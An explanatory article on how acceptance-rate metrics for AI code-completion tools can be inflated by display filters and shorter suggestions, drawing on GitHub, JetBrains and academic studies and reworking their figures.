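# How usage metrics for AI coding tools can be gamed: acceptance rates and their alternatives

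## What usage metrics count and why acceptance rate became the standard

AI coding tools use language models to write or change source code. Some work as agents that edit files on their own, sometimes for hours, after the developer describes a task. Others sit inside the code editor and suggest small pieces of code while the developer types. GitHub Copilot, which came out in 2021, is the best-known of these in-editor tools, and Cursor, Windsurf and the JetBrains editors have similar features. The companies that sell these tools and the companies that buy them want to know whether they help. Productivity is hard to observe directly, so they rely on usage metrics, which are computed from logs of what developers did with the tool's output. The most common metric for in-editor tools is the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that developers accept.

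Gaming such a metric means raising the number without making the tool more useful. A vendor can raise an acceptance rate without improving the model by showing fewer suggestions, shortening them, or changing what counts as a suggestion. How this works depends on exactly what the logs record.

### From keystroke to surviving code

When a developer types the first line of a function named sumNumbers and presses Enter, an AI coding tool may show a possible body for the function in dimmed text at the cursor. Programmers call this ghost text because it is on the screen but not yet in the file. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, pressing Tab inserts the text and pressing Escape removes it. The developer can also accept only the next word or line, or just keep typing. A newer kind of suggestion, called a next edit suggestion, proposes a change to existing code, possibly away from the cursor. If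 the developer adds a parameter to a function, the tool may propose the matching change in code that calls the function. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a paper by Microsoft engineers, reports that completion at the cursor still accounts for more than 70% of the moments at which Copilot could propose an edit.

*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) defines the events that Copilot recorded at the time. Copilot logged the first of these, the opportunity, before any ghost text appeared. An opportunity is a moment when the editor's rules allow a suggestion (for example, the cursor must not be in the middle of a word).

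An opportunity does not always lead to a model request. VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025) explains that Copilot first checks whether the developer is typing along with an earlier suggestion, then looks for a stored one, then for a request still in progress. Only if all of these fail does it build a prompt from the current file and other open files and send it to the model. It then cleans up the response and decides whether to display one line or several. If the developer has moved on by then, the response goes unused. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that at JetBrains only 31% of model requests led to displayed suggestions, and developers accepted 31% of those, so roughly one request in ten ended in accepted code.

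A developer can accept a displayed suggestion, actively dismiss it, or ignore it. The explicit cancel rate is the number of active dismissals divided by the number of suggestions shown. Companies differ on what counts as an active dismissal. De Moor and colleagues, for example, include mouse clicks and cursor movements as well as presses of the Escape key.

Other metrics track what happens to code after it is accepted. Ziegler and colleagues checked each accepted suggestion after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds, and recorded whether it was unchanged or "mostly unchanged", meaning that less than a third of the text had been edited. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes Microsoft's current metric, retained characters, which counts the accepted characters that the developer has not reverted after 30 seconds and after five minutes.

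The percentages here are ratios of averages that Ziegler and colleagues published for 2,047 Copilot users, covering four weeks in early 2022.

| Stage | Mean per developer | Rate at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 13,085 | |
| Shown | 1,872 | Shown rate: 14.3% of opportunities |
| Accepted | 504 | Acceptance rate: 26.9% of shown |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds | 329 | Persistence rate: 65.3% of accepted |
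| Unchanged after 10 minutes | 241 | Persistence rate: 47.8% of accepted |
| Mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | 382 | Fuzzy persistence rate: 75.9% of accepted |

Copilot made no suggestion at six out of seven opportunities. Within ten minutes of accepting suggestions, developers had changed or deleted about half of them, although most of the changes were small.

### Three factors

The acceptance rate describes one step in this sequence. To see how much code the tool contributes overall, one has to multiply it by what happens on either side:

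accepted characters per opportunity = shown rate × acceptance rate × mean length of an accepted suggestion

If O is the number of opportunities, S the suggestions shown, A the suggestions accepted and C the accepted characters, then C/O = (S/O) × (A/S) × (C/A), because S and A cancel. The 2022 averages give 14.3% × 26.9% × 51.3 characters, or 1.98 characters per opportunity. (The identity holds for totals. Averaging each developer's own ratio, which gives light and heavy users equal weight, yields 2.14.) Some vendors use characters per opportunity as a headline number, as in Cognition's *The Golden Metrics*.

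The acceptance rate is only the middle factor, so it can rise while the product of all three falls. For example, a tool might show 200 suggestions in 1,000 opportunities, and developers might accept 60 of them, at an average length of 50 characters. The acceptance rate is 30%, and the tool contributes 3,000 characters, or 3 per opportunity. The vendor then keeps the same model but adds a display filter, which hides the 100 suggestions with the lowest estimated chance of acceptance. Developers would have accepted 15 of those, so they now accept 45 of the remaining 100. If the average length stays the same, the acceptance rate has risen by half, to 45%, while the contribution has fallen by a quarter, to 2.25 characters per opportunity.

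The filter removed 15 suggestions the developer wanted, but it also removed 85 unwanted ones that would have taken time and attention to read. If each interruption is disruptive enough, the developer is better off overall. The acceptance rate doesn't show whether that is the case, since it would have gone up either way.

### The 2022 study

Before GitHub's work on acceptance rate, Microsoft had reported the same ratio for an earlier system, IntelliCode Compose, as a "click-through rate" of 10%, and other researchers had counted daily acceptances per user. Ziegler and colleagues, all then at GitHub, added a link between the ratio and something that people outside a product team care about.

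The researchers emailed a survey request to 17,420 users of Copilot's free technical preview who had opted in to receiving messages. Between 10 February and 6 March 2022 they received 2,047 responses that they could match to usage records, from about 12% of the people they emailed. (The paper's introduction gives a larger figure, 2,631, for survey responses.) These respondents had volunteered both to try an early tool and to answer questions about it, so they were probably fonder of it than the average programmer.

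Survey respondents rated how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, with the statement "I am more productive when using GitHub Copilot" and with eleven others about satisfaction, the quality of their code, learning, speed and mental effort. The researchers averaged each person's answers into one score and computed how strongly each usage measure correlated with it. Acceptance rate had the strongest correlation, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. It therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in the scores (0.24 squared).

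The share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after 30 seconds had a correlation of only 0.06 with the productivity score, and after ten minutes the correlation was zero. This is surprising, because a developer who accepts code and then deletes it has wasted time on both steps. Dividing the surviving suggestions by all suggestions shown gives higher correlations, 0.21 and 0.17, but that ratio is acceptance rate times persistence rate, and the correlation evidently comes mostly from acceptance. Ziegler and colleagues had a sensible explanation: a rough draft that the developer reworks may be more useful than a perfect but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes.

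However, the ranking is closer than its later reputation implies. Acceptances per opportunity had a correlation of 0.22, and accepted characters per opportunity had one of 0.19. These measures move together, and it hardly matters which one a team watches, until the vendor changes its display policy or the length of suggestions. The study covered one product with one model and included no such changes.

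More importantly, the researchers correlated acceptance rate with perceived productivity and did not measure how much work the respondents got done. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge this distinction, citing a small experiment in which developers liked Copilot but finished their tasks no faster. They also note that a developer with a faulty Tab key who accidentally accepts 80% of suggestions "will probably not be extra productive because of it". The correlation could also arise because people who are well disposed to the tool accept more suggestions and answer survey questions about it more favourably. Acceptance rate also varies for reasons that have little to do with the quality of suggestions. Among users in the United States, it averaged 21.2% during working hours and 23.5% at weekends.

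The authors advised combining metrics. Adding suggestions shown per hour, or accepted characters per hour, to a statistical model that already included acceptance rate improved its predictions slightly but measurably. They considered acceptance rate suitable for comparing incremental changes to an AI model, but declined to recommend it as the sole criterion of quality. They warned that a vendor could cut each suggestion in half, show the halves one after the other, and probably raise the rate without benefiting anyone.

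Accounts of the paper left out most of this caution. GitHub's own publicity for the study, *Research* (2022), stressed that acceptance was much higher among the users who reported the biggest productivity gains. De Moor and colleagues cite the study as showing that acceptance rate "strongly correlates with perceived productivity", which overstates a correlation of 0.24. Others dropped the word "perceived". ITPro's *GitHub* reported later GitHub figures in which less experienced developers accepted 31.9% of suggestions and the most experienced 26.2%. It concluded that the less experienced group was getting the most apparent productivity benefit, but the figures show only that this group accepted a larger share of suggestions.

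### Who uses the figure, and what they want from it

Acceptance rate spread largely because it was convenient. In LeadDev's *The rise* (2025), an article on the metric's popularity among engineering managers, Yonatan Arbel of the software company JFrog calls it "easy to instrument", and Sabrina Farmer, the chief technology officer of GitLab, values it as a common way to compare tools. Laura Tacho of DX, a firm that sells developer-productivity measurement, recalls in DX's *AI acceptance rate* that the early question was whether the tools worked. If developers had rejected nearly everything, that would have been worth knowing. Tacho now compares the metric to counting lines of code, a criticism that doesn't depend on DX's commercial interest in more elaborate measurement.

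Product teams use acceptance rates to decide what to ship. Developers accept or reject a suggestion within seconds, so an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a product, can produce a usable answer in a week or two. Measuring finished work would take far longer. A member of the Copilot team said that feeding the model text from neighbouring editor tabs gave "a huge lift in our acceptance rate and characters retained" (GitHub, 2023). *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) says that Cursor tries to keep the rate high because a low one means too many distracting suggestions.

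Companies then use the same number in announcements. Jackson and colleagues announced that their new model makes 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher accept rate. In a competitor's announcement, *Windsurf Tab v2*, Cognition complains that most marketing in this field has focused on accept rate, on the assumption that higher is better.

Vendors also show acceptance rates to their customers. GitHub (2024) advised companies that had paid for a custom Copilot model to track acceptance rates to see how much the model was improving. Its usage dashboards for customers, which left public preview in 2026 (GitHub, *Copilot metrics is now generally available*, 2026), include a "code completion acceptance rate", defined as the percentage of suggestions that users accept. GitHub tells administrators that a rising rate "suggests increasing trust and usefulness", and in the same guide recommends adding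 feedback from surveys. Anthropic gives customers of its coding agent, Claude Code, a "suggestion accept rate" as well, but it measures acceptance of edits that the agent proposes rather than of ghost text. Customers use such figures to evaluate the tools. When the business-data company Zoominfo assessed Copilot for more than 400 developers, Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues (2025), in *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo*, used acceptance rates as the quantitative measure (33% of suggestions, 20% of lines) and satisfaction surveys as the qualitative one.

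The engineers who build Copilot's models seem to have moved away from acceptance rate. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* lists separate online metrics for suggestions shown, accepted, dismissed and ignored per user, and for retained characters, but it doesn't list acceptance rate. The engineers say they use so many metrics because a gain on one can hide a loss on another.

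None of these groups wants exactly what the developer wants. A developer is better off when a suggestion saves more effort than it takes to read, and worse off when a helpful suggestion never appears. The vendor wants renewals and favourable comparisons, and it also pays for computing. De Moor and colleagues present their filters as a way to save on model requests and improve quality metrics at once. That is a legitimate aim, but it means a vendor can cut its bill and improve its headline figure by showing fewer suggestions. Any loss falls on the developer and is nearly invisible in the data, because a suggestion that never appeared can't be recorded as a rejection. The manager who bought the licences also has to justify the expense. Some managers set targets for AI use, and Arbel warns in LeadDev that developers may then accept code just to look efficient. This would improve the vendor's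 figure without the vendor doing anything.

### Goodhart's law, by design and by drift

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, usually paraphrased as the claim that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, said that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far does nothing for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. For a completion tool, the weak form would be an acceptance rate that rises while developers notice no difference, and the strong form would be one that rises because useful suggestions have disappeared.

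*Embedded Agency* (2019), following earlier work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, lists four ways the link between a measure and its goal can fail. In the regressional kind, the measure is an imperfect proxy, so selecting for it also selects for whatever else drives it. A correlation of 0.24 leaves plenty of room for such other factors. In the extremal kind, the proxy works over the ordinary range and breaks outside it. A rise in acceptance rate from 20% to 30% may well reflect better suggestions, but a tool with a rate of 95% has probably stopped offering anything the developer hadn't already thought of. In the causal kind, forcing acceptances up, as the faulty Tab key does, doesn't bring the usefulness that normally accompanies them. In the adversarial kind, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes it, adversaries attempt to game the chosen proxy.

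Only the adversarial kind requires intent. According to Cognition, a vendor could raise the minimum confidence its tool needs to display a prediction, at the risk of creating a "Captain Obvious" model that appears once an hour. In *The Golden Metrics*, Cognition gives GitHub Copilot as an example of a tool whose design decisions might inflate its acceptance rate, citing Copilot's lower rate of attempting suggestions. However, Cognition sells a rival product, and a tool may also hold back suggestions for honest reasons, such as to avoid interrupting developers.

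GitHub has given a first-hand account of drift. In *The road to better completions* (October 2025), it wrote that it had optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour a high volume of short, simple suggestions. This can happen without anyone planning it. A team tries many changes, each sincerely meant as an improvement, and ships those that do well in A/B tests. If short suggestions are easier to accept, changes that happen to shorten them will win more often than their quality warrants, and after enough rounds suggestions will be much shorter.

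A buyer who sees only the acceptance rate cannot tell whether a change in it comes from drift, deliberate gaming or a better model. A vendor that watches only that rate can do little better. GitHub says in a post that feedback from developers led it to also optimise for retained characters and other measures. The same post advertises a 12% higher acceptance rate.

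## Raising the rate by showing fewer suggestions

A display filter hides every suggestion whose estimated chance of acceptance falls below a chosen threshold. If a vendor could hide exactly the suggestions that developers were going to reject, its acceptance rate would reach 100% and developers would lose very little. No vendor can do this, because nobody knows whether a developer will accept a suggestion until the developer has seen it.

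### How a display filter works

A filter can run before the tool sends a request to the language model, or after the suggestion comes back. An early filter saves the computation needed to generate the suggestion, but it can use only the surrounding code and the developer's recent behaviour. A late filter can also use the suggestion itself. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) measured the difference on Copilot logs from Microsoft employees, by testing how often a model scored an accepted suggestion above a rejected one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A model given only the context was right 63% of the time, and one also given the suggestion was right nearly 80% of the time.

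In its first years, Copilot used a filter to decide whether to request a suggestion from the model. Parth Thakkar (2022) reverse-engineered Copilot's VS Code extension and described the filter in *copilot internals*. The extension used logistic regression to combine eleven inputs, each with a fixed weight, into a score between 0 and 1. The inputs included the programming language, the last character before the cursor, whether the developer had accepted the previous suggestion, and how long ago that was. If the score was below 0.15, the extension didn't send the request and the developer saw no suggestion.

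The weights Thakkar quotes are mostly intuitive. An opening parenthesis at the end of the text raised the sum by 0.932, and a closing one lowered it by 0.999. Something has to follow an opening parenthesis, whereas a closing one often means the developer has finished. In logistic regression, a gap of 1.93 multiplies the odds by about seven, so one character could easily determine whether Copilot made a suggestion. The filter apparently didn't apply when developers opened a separate panel to ask for suggestions.

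JetBrains' *AI Code Completion* (2025) describes a filter that decides whether to show a suggestion after the language model has generated it. Its inputs include typing speed, the number and type of imports in the file, whether the names in the suggestion refer to anything that exists, and the model's confidence. JetBrains trained the filter on anonymised logs and gave extra weight to explicit decisions. The more a developer rewrote an accepted suggestion, the less the acceptance counted, which made the training target slightly better than acceptance alone. The filter is 2.5 megabytes and runs on the developer's own computer in one or two milliseconds.

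Mozannar and colleagues combined the two approaches. An early model handles the clear cases, such as a developer who has rejected the last thirty suggestions and will probably reject the next one. In the remaining cases, the tool generates a suggestion and a late model determines whether to show it. They say GitHub put a minimal version into Copilot after seeing their work. Cursor has gone further and trains its suggestion model to make the decision itself.

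The effect on the acceptance rate depends on three numbers. Let a be the acceptance rate without the filter, h the share of suggestions that the filter hides, and q the share of those hidden suggestions that developers would have accepted. Then

acceptance rate with the filter = (a − h × q) / (1 − h)

The rate rises whenever q is smaller than a, meaning the hidden suggestions are worse than average. A vendor can easily meet this condition repeatedly, because after each round of hiding, some of the remaining suggestions will be worse than the new average. If the filter hides nothing that developers would have accepted, q is zero and the rate rises to a / (1 − h), the highest rate a filter can produce unless something else changes too.

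The logs of a filtered tool don't contain q, so to learn it, a vendor has to show some of the suggestions it would normally hide. At JetBrains, De Moor and colleagues had to switch off the existing filters to collect training examples for new ones, because a working filter biases the data. They report that this makes the product seriously worse for users. So a vendor has a practical reason not to check very often how much developers lose because of its filter.

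### Semicolons and mid-line positions

*Why You Should Not Trust All the Numbers You See*, a post on the blog of Codeium (later Windsurf), says the company could reach an acceptance rate near 100% the next day by suppressing every completion except semicolons at the ends of lines in Java. Most Java statements end with a semicolon, so these suggestions would usually be right, but they would be worthless because pressing Tab to accept a semicolon takes as many keystrokes as typing one.

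Real developers might not behave as the thought experiment assumes. Mozannar and colleagues applied their acceptance model to sessions from an earlier study of 21 programmers and looked at the suggestions it rated least likely to be accepted. Many were single punctuation marks, including semicolons, and the researchers guessed that developers hadn't noticed them because they were so small. This doesn't refute the thought experiment, because the researchers had trained the model on Python, where semicolons are rare, but it does suggest that a completion can be too trivial to accept. A vendor that wanted a very high rate would probably do better with short, obvious completions that are still worth pressing a key to accept.

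In *The Golden Metrics*, Codeium also accused its competitors of raising their acceptance rates by making no suggestions in the middle of a line. Programmers often edit there, for example when they add an argument to a function call. The post estimates that these positions make up about 33% of all opportunities for a suggestion, and says that no other tool made suggestions there. Developers accept mid-line suggestions less often than others, so a tool that skips them will have a higher acceptance rate. The post calls this "a great example of gaming acceptance rate across all tools". Codeium had a commercial interest in the claim, because it was selling mid-line suggestions as its distinguishing feature.

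The claim about Copilot's behaviour was true. Thakkar found that when the cursor was in the middle of a line, the extension sent a request only if the text to the right consisted of whitespace, closing brackets and similar characters. The claim about motive is much weaker, and an earlier post on Codeium's own blog contradicts it. In *Code Suggestions You Don't Get from Copilot*, Nick admits to not knowing why Copilot lacked the feature and guesses that GitHub had tried it and found the results too poor. Mid-line suggestions are harder to get right because they have to fit the text on both sides, and bad ones are distracting. The charge is also out of date, since GitHub listed mid-line continuations among the things it trained its October 2025 completion model to do.

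Codeium's figures allow a rough estimate of how much output a tool would lose by not making mid-line suggestions. Its tool contributed 0.30 accepted characters per mid-line opportunity and 1.78 per end-of-line opportunity. If a third of opportunities were mid-line, they supplied about 8% of the accepted characters. Those characters may be more valuable than the rest, though, since changing existing code is fiddly work.

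### The break-even probability

A filter raises the acceptance rate by hiding suggestions that are less likely than average to be accepted, but it helps the developer only if the hidden suggestions would have taken more time than they saved. Mozannar and colleagues worked out the point at which a suggestion takes more time than it saves.

Suppose a tool shows a suggestion that the developer will accept with probability p. The developer spends time V checking it, and perhaps also time L waiting for it to appear. If the developer accepts it, editing it into shape takes time E. If not, writing the code by hand takes time W. The expected total is

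time with the suggestion = V + L + p × E + (1 − p) × W

Without the suggestion, the developer writes the code by hand, which takes W. Subtracting the first quantity from the second gives the expected saving:

time saved = p × (W − E) − V − L

The saving is zero when p equals the break-even probability:

break-even probability = (V + L) / (W − E)

Below this value, the suggestion wastes time on average and the tool should hide it. The derivation requires W, the time to write the code by hand, to be larger than E, the time to fix the suggestion, since otherwise the suggestion can never save time. Latency counts only if the developer is waiting for the suggestion.

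Suppose a suggestion appears instantly and takes 3 seconds to check, and the code takes 15 seconds to write by hand or 3 seconds to edit after acceptance. The break-even probability of acceptance is 3 / (15 − 3), or 25%. On average, a suggestion with an 80% chance of acceptance saves 6.6 seconds, one with a 40% chance saves 1.8 seconds, and one with a 10% chance wastes 1.8 seconds.

Suppose the tool has 100 opportunities to make a suggestion. The chance of acceptance is 80% in 20 of them, 40% in 30, and 10% in the other 50.

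| Display policy | Suggestions shown | Expected acceptances | Acceptance rate | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything | 100 | 33 | 33% | 96 s |
| Hide below 25% | 50 | 28 | 56% | 186 s |
| Hide below 60% | 20 | 16 | 80% | 132 s |

Moving from the first policy to the second nearly doubles the time saved, even though the developer gets five fewer useful suggestions. Moving from the second to the third reduces the time saved by 54 seconds. The acceptance rate rises by about the same amount each time, so a product team that watched only that rate would consider both changes successful.

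The best policy depends on how long a developer takes to check a suggestion and how much time an acceptance saves, and the vendor knows neither. If this developer could check a suggestion in one second, the break-even probability would fall to about 8%. Showing everything would then be best, saving 296 seconds, compared with 286 for the 25% threshold and 172 for the 60% threshold. If checking took six seconds, the break-even probability would be 50% and the 60% threshold would be best. The three policies' acceptance rates would be 33%, 56% and 80% however long checking took. Nobody can tell from the 15% figure alone whether Copilot's cut-off was too high or too low. It would be right for a developer who gains 12 seconds from an acceptance and needs 1.8 seconds to check a suggestion.

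A vendor may not be able to estimate these times accurately from its logs. Mozannar and colleagues tried to predict how long programmers took to check each suggestion, and their best model explained only 13% of the variation. They expected editing and writing times to be even harder to predict. Their filter therefore uses the predicted chance of acceptance instead of a direct calculation of the saving, and a threshold limits how many wanted suggestions it hides. This is a reasonable compromise, but it means the filter doesn't apply the break-even rule.

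The simple formula also assumes that a rejected suggestion has no effect on the work that follows. But a developer may reject a suggestion and still take an idea from it, such as the name of a forgotten function. The longer formula in the paper's appendix accounts for such effects. If seeing the rejected suggestion cuts the writing time in the example from 15 to 14 seconds, the break-even probability drops from 25% to 18%. If the suggestion instead distracts the developer and adds two seconds, the break-even probability rises to 36%. A filter that learns from acceptances treats helpful and distracting rejected suggestions the same way.

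Whether a developer accepts a suggestion also depends on what they are doing at the time. In the study of 21 programmers, participants reviewed their sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each point, such as thinking about the code or looking at documentation. When Mozannar and colleagues added these labels to a model that predicted acceptance, its accuracy rose from 62% to 84%. An editor can't detect most of this activity, so a filter will sometimes hide a good suggestion from a developer who was ready for it.

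### A replay on 535 programmers

To test their filter, Mozannar and colleagues replayed two weeks of Copilot logs, which covered 168,807 suggestions shown to 535 Microsoft programmers working in Python. They trained the filter on one part of the data, then checked which suggestions it would have hidden in another part. The programmers had seen all of these suggestions, so the logs also recorded whether they accepted the ones the filter would have hidden. The replay therefore measures q, which can't be observed in a product that already filters its suggestions.

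Programmers accepted 22.5% of the suggestions in the test data. At its stricter setting, the filter would have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, of which programmers had accepted 8.7%. The paper gives the resulting acceptance rate as 45.6%, just over double the original.

The 45.6% figure is wrong. Of every thousand suggestions, programmers accepted 225. The filter hides 529, including 46 that programmers accepted, which leaves 471 suggestions and 179 acceptances, a rate of 38.0%. The printed formula treats the lost acceptances as 4.6% of all acceptances, when they are 4.6% of all suggestions. Mozannar and colleagues did say that they expected 45.6% to be an overestimate, but the error also understates the share of acceptances lost to the filter, which is 46 of 225, or about a fifth.

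The paper's headline result contains the same error. At a milder setting, the filter hides 25.3% of suggestions, of which programmers had accepted 5.3%. Mozannar and colleagues report that this raises the acceptance rate by 7.2 percentage points. The correct increase is 5.8 points, to 28.3%, and the filter hides 6% of the suggestions that programmers had accepted.

Would losing a fifth of acceptances be a bad trade? Not necessarily. With the illustrative times above, a suggestion with an 8.7% chance of acceptance wastes about two seconds, so hiding 529 of them would save the programmers around 17 minutes. The filter would stop paying off only if checking took about one second or less. Many developers probably do dismiss a one-line suggestion that quickly, and few can do so with ten lines of unfamiliar code. The replay can't settle the matter, because it contains no measurement of time saved.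 Mozannar and colleagues say that only a user study could show whether the filter makes programmers more productive. They cite Goodhart's law and warn that a filter without enough data on a programmer's kind of work could hide useful suggestions. (In a separate experiment, a similar model used to choose among suggestions often favoured very short ones.)

### Tests with live users

JetBrains has since tested its filters on people using its editors. De Moor and colleagues ran an A/B test of a late filter for each of three programming languages, and a larger test of an early filter. They report changes in the acceptance rate, the explicit cancel rate, and the ratio of completed code, which is the share of all written characters that came from code completion. The percentages are relative changes, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

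| Filter and language | Developers in each group | Acceptance rate | Explicit cancel rate | Ratio of completed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late, Java | 151 and 127 | +46.5% | −36.7% | −9.6% (n.s.) |
| Late, Python | 111 and 94 | +32.9% | −15.5% (n.s.) | −14.0% (n.s.) |
| Late, Kotlin | 95 and 62 | +47.6% | −35.0% (n.s.) | −13.9% (n.s.) |
| Early, Kotlin | 1,740 and 1,771 | +2.7% | −4.5% | −2.4% |

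The late filter raised the acceptance rate by a third to a half, but the tool wrote 10 to 14% less of the developers' code. De Moor and colleagues call the ratio of completed code their main metric of quality, and it fell in all four tests. The paper's subtitle is "Improving Completion Quality Metrics", but they acknowledge this decline.

None of the three falls under the late filter was statistically significant, so any one of them could be due to chance. But the groups were small enough that the test could easily miss a real loss of 10%. If the filter had no effect on the ratio, all three results would be negative about one time in eight. The test of the early filter gives better evidence, because its groups were more than ten times as large. The drop was only 2.4%, but the paper marks it as statistically significant. Both groups in that test already had the late filter, so the 2.4% was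 in addition to any drop the late filter had caused.

These results seem to conflict with JetBrains's 2025 announcement that its filter had raised the acceptance rate by about 50% and cut explicit cancels by about 40%, "all while keeping the ratio of completed code steady". The two may describe different versions of the filter. Or "steady" may have meant only that the test found no significant change, which would also be true of the 2026 results. Readers can't tell, because the 2025 post doesn't give the size of its test groups.

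JetBrains set the early filter to block about 20% of requests, but the number of suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues conclude that developers changed how they worked with the tool, which created more opportunities for completion. An estimate from old logs could not have revealed this effect, because it assumes that developers behave the same way with the filter as without it.

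A filter doesn't always raise the acceptance rate. In an earlier study, *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024), de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi tested four early filters for two weeks on 34 users of a university's completion plugin. All four had looked useful on past data, but the best one blocked 34% of requests and left the acceptance rate almost unchanged, at 1.44% compared with 1.42% without a filter. A simple filter modelled on Copilot's blocked 29% of requests, and the acceptance rate fell to 0.62%. By the formula above, suggestions for the requests it blocked would have been accepted more often than average. The result rests on only a few dozen acceptances, and the rates were low even without a filter because the researchers had the plugin request suggestions at almost every cursor position.

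The study with the largest reported gain also has the weakest design. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes an early filter that uses no code as input. It predicts acceptance from behaviour such as typing speed, pauses and use of the undo command, and blocks a request if the predicted chance is 10% or less. The filter ran in a VS Code plugin that nine developers used regularly at the researchers' own centre. Before the filter was added, developers accepted 427 of 2,319 suggestions, or 18.4%. Afterwards, the filter blocked 768 of 2,190 requests, about 35%, and developers accepted 486 of the remaining 1,422 suggestions, or 34.2%.

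The filter can't explain the whole sixteen-point increase. Even if every blocked request would have led to a rejection, removing 35% of suggestions would raise the acceptance rate from 18.4% to only 28.3% (18.4 / 0.65). On test data, the filter blocked 41.6% of the suggestions that developers had rejected and 3.5% of those they had accepted, which would give a rate of about 27%. So the filter explains perhaps nine of the sixteen points.

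The number of accepted suggestions also rose, from 184 per thousand requests before the filter to 222 afterwards. A filter can only remove suggestions, so it can't directly add acceptances. Most participants had never used an AI plugin in their editor before, and they may have got better at using one. Their tasks may also have changed. Or fewer interruptions may have made them more receptive to the remaining suggestions, which would be a real benefit of the filter. The study compared one period with a later one and had no control group, so it can't separate these explanations. Al Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this limits causal claims. They also report an extremely small p-value, but their test treats every suggestion as independent, even though nine people accounted for nearly all of them. No significance test can correct for a missing control group either.

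The strongest input to this filter was the developer's own recent record of accepting suggestions. That record is a sensible predictor, but using it raises the acceptance rate even if nobody's behaviour changes. A developer who has just rejected several suggestions sees fewer of them, and one who has been accepting them sees more, so the displayed suggestions come increasingly from people and moments that were already favourable. Sceptical developers also get fewer chances to change their minds.

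### GitHub's next edit releases

*Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* (2025) reports A/B tests of three new versions of the model behind Copilot's next edit suggestions, each compared with the version then in use. It gives the changes in the shown rate, the acceptance rate and the hide rate, which is how often developers dismissed a suggestion. It doesn't give the change in acceptances per opportunity, but this can be calculated from the changes in the shown rate and the acceptance rate. For April, the shown rate rose 17.9% and the acceptance rate rose 10.0%, so acceptances per opportunity rose about 30% (1.179 × 1.100 = 1.297).

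| 2025 release | Shown rate | Acceptance rate | Acceptances per opportunity (calculated) | Hide rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +29.7% | −17.5% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0.0% | −20.0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% | −25.6% |

The November release had the highest acceptance rate of the three, and the April release had the lowest. Ranking the releases by the number of suggestions developers accepted reverses the order. The April model offered more edits than the model before it, and developers accepted a larger share of them, which is hard to explain unless the model was better. The May and November models offered fewer edits, and total acceptances stayed level in May and fell slightly in November.

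GitHub says it made the change because developers complained that the tool showed too many suggestions. For the May release, the company improved the quality of suggestions and made the model propose changes less often. It added training examples in which the right response was to suggest nothing, and it adjusted the display thresholds. GitHub also says that other developers wanted the opposite, a tool that makes suggestions immediately and continuously, and it compares the disagreement to the argument over tabs and spaces.

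The falling hide rate supports GitHub's account. GitHub doesn't say whether it divides dismissals by suggestions shown or by opportunities. If it divides by suggestions shown, developers dismissed 44% fewer suggestions per opportunity in November, because they saw fewer suggestions and dismissed a smaller share of them. If it divides by opportunities, the drop was 26%. Either way, developers accepted 4.5% fewer edits and dismissed at least a quarter fewer. Many would accept that tradeoff, especially for next edit suggestions, which can pull attention away from the line being written.

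The 4.5% drop may understate the effect of showing fewer suggestions. GitHub says that the November model also produced better suggestions, which should have increased acceptances and offset part of the loss. GitHub also doesn't report how large the accepted edits were. Acceptances per opportunity includes only the first two of the three factors, so the total amount of accepted code could have risen or fallen.

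If developers disagree about how often they want suggestions, the vendor can let them choose. Microsoft (2025) added controls to Visual Studio after users complained that Copilot's completions were too intrusive. In early 2026, VS Code added an "eagerness" option, which its changelog describes as a choice between frequency and relevance (copy kept by CoCalc, 2026). In October, Microsoft (2026) presented a configurable version for Copilot's inline suggestions in general. This is probably the fairest solution for developers, who can judge better than any filter how much an interruption disrupts their work. But it makes the acceptance rate harder to interpret, because if two teams use the same model, the one that chooses the quieter setting will probably report the higher rate.

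## Raising the rate by shortening suggestions

A vendor can also raise its acceptance rate without hiding any suggestions, by cutting the end off each one. For example, a tool can propose only the first line of a function body instead of the whole body. The shortened suggestion is always at least as likely to be right as the full one, because it is right whenever the full one is and can still be right when a later line is wrong.

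Developers usually find fewer reasons to reject one line of code than five. But acceptance doesn't depend only on whether the code is right. Developers may ignore a suggestion that is too short to be worth a keypress, or accept a flawed block because fixing it is quicker than writing it.

### The line-by-line model

Suppose each line of a suggestion has an 80% chance of being right, regardless of the other lines, and the developer accepts a suggestion only if every line is right. For a suggestion of n lines,

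chance of acceptance = 0.8ⁿ

expected accepted lines = n × 0.8ⁿ

| Lines in the suggestion | Chance of acceptance | Expected accepted lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 64% | 1.28 |
| 3 | 51% | 1.54 |
| 4 | 41% | 1.64 |
| 5 | 33% | 1.64 |
| 8 | 17% | 1.34 |
| 10 | 11% | 1.07 |

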